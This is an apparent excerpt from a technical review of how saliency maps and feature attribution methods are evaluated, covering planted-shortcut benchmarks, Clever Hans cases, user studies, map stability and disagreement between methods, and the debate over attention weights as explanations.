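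Whether the metric is still evidence depends on what we want to know. For the photograph with four patches, we could try all 24 orders and pick the one with the lowest deletion area. That order would lower the output fastest as we black out the patches. If that is all we mean by faithfulness, optimising the metric is the best thing to do, and an explanation with a lower area is better by definition.

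Most users want to know what the network relied on in the original photograph, which the metric measures only indirectly. The metric was more convincing when methods were designed without it, because a map was then unlikely to score well by exploiting the network's response to black squares. Optimising for the metric favours anything that lowers the area, including such responses. Insertion has a similar weakness. If a map reveals a dog-shaped region on a blurred background, the outline may raise the output for "dog" even if the network relied on the fur in the original photograph. A convincing check would need replacements that weren't used to train the method, or a network whose important features are already known.

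## Do the maps find features a network is known to use?

To know in advance what a network uses, researchers can alter its training data so that a chosen feature predicts the label. They then confirm that the network relies on this feature and check whether the maps highlight it. The feature usually imitates a shortcut, such as a hospital watermark on an X-ray, because developers often use attribution methods to look for shortcuts.

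### Planting a feature in photographs

Adding a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer doesn't force a network to use the watermark, because it could still go by the tumour. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, therefore weakened the original evidence as well:

1. Keep each label with probability r and otherwise switch it to the other class. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so nothing in the original images predicts them.
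2. Alter part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to all the positive images.
3. Train a network and test it on new images with the same alterations. A network that ignores the alterations has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, so a clearly higher accuracy shows that it uses them.
4. Add up the sizes of the attributions in the altered region and divide by the total for the whole image.

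The region in the last step must include every place where an alteration could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. A map that highlights the empty edge may be correct, although some earlier benchmarks would have marked it wrong.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, with random labels and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%, so nearly all of the attribution for these networks should have fallen on the altered region. None of the methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to this. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image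 on average. An evenly spread map would have placed 40% there. The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, which is a problem when the absence is the reason for a negative prediction.

A target of 100% may be too strict for some of the alterations. A network might recognise a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, and so use both the patch and the surroundings. The linear model in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data similarly used uninformative features to cancel noise. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the photograph.

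### Shortcuts in text

Zhou and colleagues also gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. Their network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. Although only the articles predicted the label, they received just 8.6% of the network's attention, which some researchers read as attribution, and they made up 7.9% of the words. One likely reason is that this network combines each word with its context before it computes the attention weights, so a high weight on a neighbouring word can also pass on information about an article.

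Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts without destroying the original task. They enlarged datasets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments by 20% each, adding synthetic examples whose labels depended on invented tokens. In the simplest version a single token determined the label, and in a harder one the order of two tokens did.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcut. The models trained on the enlarged datasets were at least 99.7% accurate on new synthetic examples, while models trained only on the original data were right half the time, as expected from guessing. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the fraction of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, looking only at the top token or the top two according to the length of the shortcut. They tested BERT, an early transformer, and an LSTM, an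 older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. These are some of the results for short film reviews:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

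The plain gradient was almost perfect for BERT but typically found only one token of the pair for the LSTM. Gradient times input did well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. Small choices within a method mattered as much. A vector represents each token, so a token's gradient has many components. The table scores each token by the length of its gradient. Averaging the components instead, so that positive and negative ones cancel, reduced the precision for BERT on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to 0.41. For Integrated Gradients, replacing the baseline of zeros with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word raised the precision from 0.29 to 0.71. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little, but these are large enough to take seriously.

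### Gradients that leak

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images by stacking two square blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the label, and the other contained a pattern of lines that was the same for both classes. The digit was on top in half the images. Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the networks' gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

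Shah and colleagues suspected that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, an effect they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. With this version, the gradients highlighted the digit but not the pattern.

A small model shows how leakage can arise. Suppose each example has two inputs, a and b. One of them is 1 if the example is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the other is 0. The model f = a + b classifies every example correctly. When a = 1 and b = 0, all the evidence is in a, but the model's sensitivity to each input is 1. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer. On their simplified data, there is a network that separates the classes by the widest possible margin and whose gradient is equally large in every block that could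 contain the evidence and zero in the others.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since changing b would change the output, but it doesn't show where the evidence is in this particular image. For that, a reader needs the contributions, which in the small model are 1 for a and 0 for b when the baseline is zero.

Leakage also depends on how the network was trained. Shah and colleagues trained some networks to resist small changes designed to fool them, and the gradients of these robust networks highlighted only the digit. They found a similar contrast on ordinary photographs by retraining networks on only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest. For standard networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative when less than 40% of the image remained. This retraining test is weaker evidence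 than the stacked blocks, because the shape of the remaining pixels can itself reveal the class, as Rong and colleagues later showed.

### Shortcuts that maps have uncovered

Maps have also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. One was a deep network and the other an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. LRP maps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, but in some photographs the maps for the older model highlighted a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

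By editing photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut that the maps had suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer classified it as a horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse.

The deep network had also learned a shortcut. The researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border, and the network used this padding, which was mostly plain blue sky in aeroplane pictures. They missed the shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, but found it with SpRAy, which groups similar maps from many images so that a person can examine a few typical patterns. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes later uses of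 clustering and notes that a person still has to judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a shortcut or a valid strategy.

*Feature salience* (2026) disputes the conclusion many researchers drew from the source tag, that LRP can systematically reveal what a model has learned. It argues that one highlighted watermark doesn't show this, because maps tend to highlight whatever is visually conspicuous, whether or not it is informative. The edits showed that the older model did depend on the source tag, so the objection doesn't hold in that case. But they didn't measure how often a map highlights a tag that a model ignores, or how many shortcuts the maps missed.

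In another well-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose to see whether LIME would expose it. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations:

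| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly drew the students' attention to the snow. But no comparison group saw the photographs and answered the questions a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the repetition. Nearly half the students had already suspected the snow, a large and familiar object that a map can easily mark.

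### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed photographs of birds on sky backgrounds and photographs of dogs on bamboo backgrounds. A network trained on these images classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the maps from the methods they tested emphasised the background. Zhou and colleagues later found that a network trained on this dataset could also do well on the animals alone, so a faithful map need not have highlighted only the background.

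Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With plain gradient maps or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty model didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected a model that had learned from wrong labels, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

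A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has a harder task, because the images they inspect may not contain it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case with three planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They added each to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on a shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. To count as a "shortcut network", a network had to switch more than 85% of these images; to count as clean, it had to switch less than 10%.

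They compared maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the 2018 randomisation tests. The table gives their results for networks that estimate children's ages from X-rays of the hand, with the hospital tag as the shortcut. The ideal map marks only the tag:

| Method | Shortcut network's map and the ideal map | Clean network's map and the ideal map | The two networks' maps for images without the tag |
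|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but tended to mark it even when the network did not. This supports the argument about conspicuous features, though some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both the maps and the ideal map. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

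Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no warning of the shortcut for images without the tag. The figures in the last column are ambiguous evidence for this. By their rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the two networks' maps did look different for three of the methods. But a developer usually has no clean network for comparison, and a difference between two maps doesn't identify the shortcut.

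The researchers also ran a study with 200 participants, half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned, compared with 4 for those who saw only its predictions. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user.

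Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain evidence of a shortcut that people don't see. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones on simple computer-drawn shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell which kind of network had produced a single map. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on maps from networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present, but the classifier had learned from labelled examples of the same shortcut, and a developer who could supply those examples would already know about the shortcut.

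A saliency map can't show the cause of a prediction when that cause isn't in the image. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to associate a planted patch with sheep, and it misclassified a photograph without the patch. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the missing patch, but a search for the training images that most influenced the prediction found sheep with the patch.

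### Do maps help people predict or correct a model?

If people understand a network, they should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 participants and a network that recognises objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether the network would report a cat or a horse. To help them predict, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half also saw LRP maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

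Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. Even with maps, people predicted fewer than half of the network's errors, partly because they overestimated how often it would succeed. The maps did change what people noticed. When participants with maps named features they thought the network used, 84% were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% for participants without maps. Those with maps paid less attention to properties such as colour and image quality, which can also cause errors.

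Ribeiro and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result for correcting a model. Their newsgroup classifier, which relied on words like "Posting", was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism. Recruits without machine learning expertise looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, and it did much better on the web pages, which the recruits had never seen. Alqaraawi and colleagues objected that the experiment had no comparison group that worked without explanations. People might also have found many of the bad words in a plain list.

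More recent evidence comes largely from medicine. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians generally rated attribution maps favourably, but the most rigorous studies were less positive. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, so the prediction accounted for almost all of the improvement. When participants changed a decision because of an explanation, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

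Individual cases can look better than the average. In a 2025 study of genetic syndromes, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants who saw maps improved more on one photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome than participants who saw only the AI's prediction. A medical expert suggested that the map had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers chose this photograph because the groups differed so much on it, so it doesn't show how often maps help.

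In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, a 2026 study, saliency maps had the lowest average satisfaction rating of the explanations tested. One surgeon remarked that a map doesn't show whether the AI is confident. Another complained that the maps emphasised the most obvious anatomical boundaries over the neighbouring areas where surgery is most dangerous. Both complaints are about usefulness and could apply even to a perfectly faithful map.

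### Agreement with radiologists

Chest X-ray researchers often compare a map with the boxes that radiologists draw around abnormalities. Good agreement doesn't show that the map is faithful, just as it doesn't when maps are tested on finding objects in photographs. If a network detects arthritis from a hospital tag, a faithful map will highlight the tag and miss the radiologist's box.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from two convolutional networks and a transformer. They measured how much of the attribution fell inside boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even when the predictions were correct, the average share was at most 15.3%. This figure is hard to interpret without the size of the boxes, because it would be about three times the chance level if a box covered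 5% of the image but no better than chance if it covered 15%. Low overlap also leaves open whether the network used other evidence or the map misrepresented what it used.

The maps for incorrect predictions are more informative. When a network predicted the wrong disease, its maps still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance. For the transformer, the researchers classified 51.4% of the missed findings as "attentive", including every missed case of an enlarged heart. A reviewer who saw a real abnormality highlighted might therefore trust a wrong diagnosis. The map could still be faithful, because a network can use the right region and predict the wrong disease.

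Zain and colleagues also randomised the networks' weights to test whether the maps depended on the network, rather than whether they agreed with the radiologist. The correlation between the original and new maps was 0.51 for the convolutional network DenseNet-121, which narrowly failed the test, and 0.26 and −0.16 for the other networks. The test doesn't measure whether the diagnoses were right.

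### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features are usually simpler than those networks learn from ordinary data. A watermark stays in one place and can predict the label perfectly, whereas a natural class may depend on many weak, overlapping cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a heat map can't easily separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as a background's texture and a colour cast over it. The study recommends clustering attributions from deeper layers, where separate channels may respond to each cue.

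Zhou and colleagues moved closer to natural conditions by making the labels less random, so that the birds themselves also predicted the label. The correct attribution is then no longer obvious. They divided the credit for the network's accuracy between the planted feature and the rest of the image using Shapley values. A perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 with the planted feature, 0.5 with neither source of information, and at most r with only the rest of the image. If it reaches r, the planted feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and 1 − r when it comes second. The average is (1.5 − r)/2, and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the planted feature a share of

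1.5 − r

This is the minimum share, because the network may use the birds less than it could. At r = 0.5, the planted feature should get all the credit, but at r = 0.8 any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. SHAP followed the expected decline for watermarks, and the plain gradient stayed in the permitted range for images with a watermark. No method followed the expected decline for the other kinds of alteration. The test is less direct than the one with random labels, because it compares maps of individual predictions with a division of the network's overall accuracy.

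*AttributionLab* (2023) defends fully synthetic tests, even if the data and networks look primitive, because they let researchers examine a method under controlled conditions before anyone deploys it. Failures on these tests should be taken seriously, because a method that can't find a token that completely determines the label is unlikely to be dependable with subtler evidence. Successes are harder to generalise, since the plain gradient's near-perfect results for BERT didn't hold for an LSTM with the same shortcut.

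Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" for this reason. Before using a method on a real model, developers plant a feature of the kind they are worried about in their own data, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the method finds it. They then don't have to generalise from someone else's dataset and architecture, but they still have to think of the right kind of feature to plant.

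## How stable are the maps, and do the methods agree?

Outside such experiments, a developer rarely knows which features a network uses, but can still check whether a map stays the same when nothing relevant has changed and whether another method produces a similar map. Passing these checks doesn't show that a map is faithful, because a method that gave every photograph the same map would be perfectly stable. Failing one is more informative, but the cause may be the method, the baseline or the network.

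### Shifting the input

The model f = 2x has an output of 2 when x = 1. If we record every input as a number one higher, x becomes 2, and adding a bias of −2 to compensate makes the model f = 2x − 2. The output and gradient are both still 2, but gradient times input rises from 2 × 1 = 2 to 2 × 2 = 4.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, argued that a reliable method must satisfy input invariance. This means that its maps respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does, so a shift that makes no difference to the model should make no difference to the map. A network can cancel any constant shift m in its first layer if each unit's bias changes from b to b − w · m:

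w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

All the later layers then receive the same values as before.

Kindermans and colleagues built two such networks for MNIST digits. One took pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the other took values from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps.

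Integrated Gradients gives the same attribution for both models if the baseline shifts along with the input. In the small example, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 2 for the original model and 4 for the shifted one. Both satisfy completeness, since the shifted model outputs −2 at x = 0. But the input that used to be 0 is now 1, and with a baseline of 1, the shifted model's attribution is (2 − 1) × 2 = 2 again. Similarly, a baseline of zeros is a black image for the first digit network and a white one for the second. Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the baseline is the darkest value in the data, which moves with the shift.

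They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and Integrated Gradients failed with both baselines. The darkest value is a single number, so it can't offset a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would solve this too, because neither the difference x − x′ nor the gradients along the line would change.

For Integrated Gradients, the problem is what the baseline represents. Image software often subtracts the average colour before it runs a network, so a baseline of zeros represents the average colour, not black. A user who doesn't know this may misread the map. Kindermans and colleagues were most concerned about audio and language, where people can't easily spot a strange attribution by looking at it.

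### Small changes to a photograph

A very slight change to the input can also change a map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, a change that is hard to see. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

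The measure is strict, because a highlight that moves by a single pixel counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues noted that the random changes mainly affected small areas and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading without changing the prediction.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, traced this instability to the curvature of the network's output surface. All the images that produce a given output form a surface, much as points of equal height on a hill form a contour line. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns as the surface bends. Where it bends sharply, a small step can leave the gradient pointing in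 a very different direction.

The contour of the earlier function f = max(a, b) for an output of 1 bends at a right angle between a = 1, b = 0.99 and a = 0.99, b = 1, so the sensitivities swap abruptly.

For networks without such corners, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on how far the map can change:

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

Here p and q are two images with the same output, and h is the gradient rescaled to length 1. λ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that region, and d is the distance from p to q along the surface. If the contour is a circle with a radius of 10, λ is 0.1, and a step of 0.5 changes h by at most 0.05. If the radius is 0.5, λ is 2, and the same step changes h by at most 1. The distance along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two almost identical images can have very different maps.

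In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore computed the maps from a smoothed copy of the network, in which each ReLU became a softplus function:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β rounds the corners more. We can write max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) and replace the ReLU in the same way. With β = 1, the sensitivity to a is 0.5025 at the first point and 0.4975 at the second, so the map barely changes. With β = 1,000, the sensitivity still falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

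Smoothing made the maps more stable and took only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with one layer, the two techniques are equivalent if SmoothGrad uses unlimited copies and a suitable noise distribution. Smoothing therefore explains a different function from the original network, as SmoothGrad does.

### Is the method unstable, or the network?

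Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient map is supposed to measure the network's sensitivity at one input. It did so correctly before and after the change, but the sensitivity itself was different. For max(a, b), a gradient map that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the two inputs.

This is a good defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but other methods can give steadier attributions for the same function. With a baseline of a = b = 0, the Shapley values at a = 1, b = 0.99 are 0.505 for a and 0.495 for b. At the second point the two values swap, so each changes by only 0.01. Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to a and 0 to b at the first point, and the reverse at the second. Both methods satisfy completeness, so the size of the jump depends on how a method divides the credit as well as on the network.

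Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to measure the method's share of the instability separately. They objected that the usual tests compare images that look alike to a person, even if the network treats them differently. In one of their examples, slight random noise caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies. They proposed counting an image x̃ as similar to x only if it meets two conditions:

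‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |S(x̃) − S(x)| ≤ δ

S is the score of the predicted class, and ρ and δ are limits that the tester chooses. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the attributions for x and those for similar images. A lower OSR means a more stable method.

The test of OSR used a good and a bad network trained on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older measure ranked Integrated Gradients as the least stable method for the good CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most stable for the bad one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for good and bad networks.

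We would expect a constant order if OSR measured a property of the method, but the order could have other causes. Multiplying all of a method's attributions by ten also multiplies its OSR by ten, so OSR may partly measure the size of the attributions. The limit on the score was also loose. In the examples that Kiourti and colleagues show, δ is 5, and a fall of 5 in one class's score divides its odds against any class whose score is unchanged by about 148.

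A tighter limit would not fix the more basic problem that a network can reach the same score from different evidence. For example, the two input points for max(a, b) give exactly the same output, so OSR would count the gradient as unstable there even though it is correct at both.

Kiourti and colleagues also compared stability with faithfulness, which they measured by removing features. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but did worst on the removal test, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and did better. The researchers asked whether stability trades off against faithfulness. The test may explain part of the pattern, since removing features favours methods that estimate contributions over those that measure sensitivity.

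### Changes that alter the prediction

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, used a simpler filter, comparing two maps only if the network's top class stayed the same. They took about 70,000 images and rotated them by 15 degrees, shifted them sideways by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them. In some conditions, the top class changed for up to 99% of the image pairs. Even a perfect method should often give different maps for such pairs, so an unfiltered test would have been a poor measure of the methods' stability.

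That figure comes from CIFAR-10 and COCO, and the researchers had not fine-tuned their networks on either dataset. On ImageNet, which the networks had been trained on, 63.3% of the pairs kept their prediction. The exact rates are uncertain because the published figures average 13% over the five kinds of change but 35% over the three datasets, and these averages should be equal if they cover the same pairs.

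The table shows how similar the maps were for the ImageNet pairs that passed the filter. GradientSHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients, uses random sampling. The study rescales rank correlations so that 0.5 means unrelated, and the table converts them back to the usual scale, where 0 means unrelated.

| Method | Visual similarity (SSIM) | Rank correlation | Overlap of the 100 highest values |
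|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse grid absorbs small changes, which would make its stability partly a result of its low resolution. LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so it can explain the same prediction differently each time it runs, even though the network hasn't changed.

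Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also found that rotation disturbed the maps more than noise did, but they acknowledge that rotation breaks the alignment of the maps. If rotation moves a dog within the picture, a faithful map has to move with it, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts this movement as instability.

### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

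The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their sign. Nearly all thought the numbers themselves weren't comparable across methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks income, debts and age as the top three reasons for a refusal, and another ranks debts, income and postcode as its top three. They share two of the three features, so their feature agreement is ⅔. No feature has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.

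One study compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.

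Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients estimate contributions. On the data about defendants, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but each disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. The same pattern appeared for logistic regression, which is a linear model apart from the final conversion to a probability. As with f = 3a − 2b, the sensitivity and contribution rankings can both be correct.

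Methods can also agree without being faithful to the network. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear surrogate to altered images, so they can share the same errors. They also ranked a few large regions, whereas the gradient methods ranked individual pixels.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). A match with intuition suggests that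 an explanation is plausible, but none of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses (12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear approach. The other two suggested using a measure of faithfulness, which is better but not a complete solution, because these measures also give conflicting results.

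*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This could help if the training produces a simpler model whose features have similar effects whichever method measures them. But the training changes the model and doesn't show which explanation of the original was right.

### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights resemble attributions, and a model with attention already computes them for every prediction. In many text classifiers of the 2010s, an LSTM produced a hidden vector hₜ for each word. An attention layer then gave each word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

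In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that it was a mistake to treat attention weights as explanations. If the weights were faithful explanations, ranking words by weight should give a similar order to ranking them by other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations on classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

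They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with importance measured by deleting one word at a time. On newsgroup posts, both averages were close to zero. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler component that processed each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. The likely reason, as in Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, is that the LSTM had already mixed each word with its context.

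For the second expectation, Jain and Wallace looked for different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model put most weight on "waste". Moving the weight to "was" left the output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. They concluded that neither word could be singled out as responsible. To see how different weights can give the same output, suppose three words have hidden values of 4, 4 and 0. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a weighted average of 3.6, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

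Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about rankings but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each review. An average film review had 179 words, each with a weight they could adjust, and they had only one output to preserve. The experiment didn't show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

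"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. Setting all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. If equal weights work almost as well, it is unsurprising that shuffled ones do too. On medical records of diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so the attention layer mattered more there.

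Next, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. They succeeded, although the weights couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's hand-made ones without affecting the predictions. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple model that looked at each word in isolation. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
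|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. But this test has the same limitation as retraining a network after removing pixels. It shows that the weights pick out words that predict the label, but the LSTM may have used other words. The alternative model made good predictions with weights that were useless to the simple model, presumably because its hidden vectors stored the evidence in other positions.

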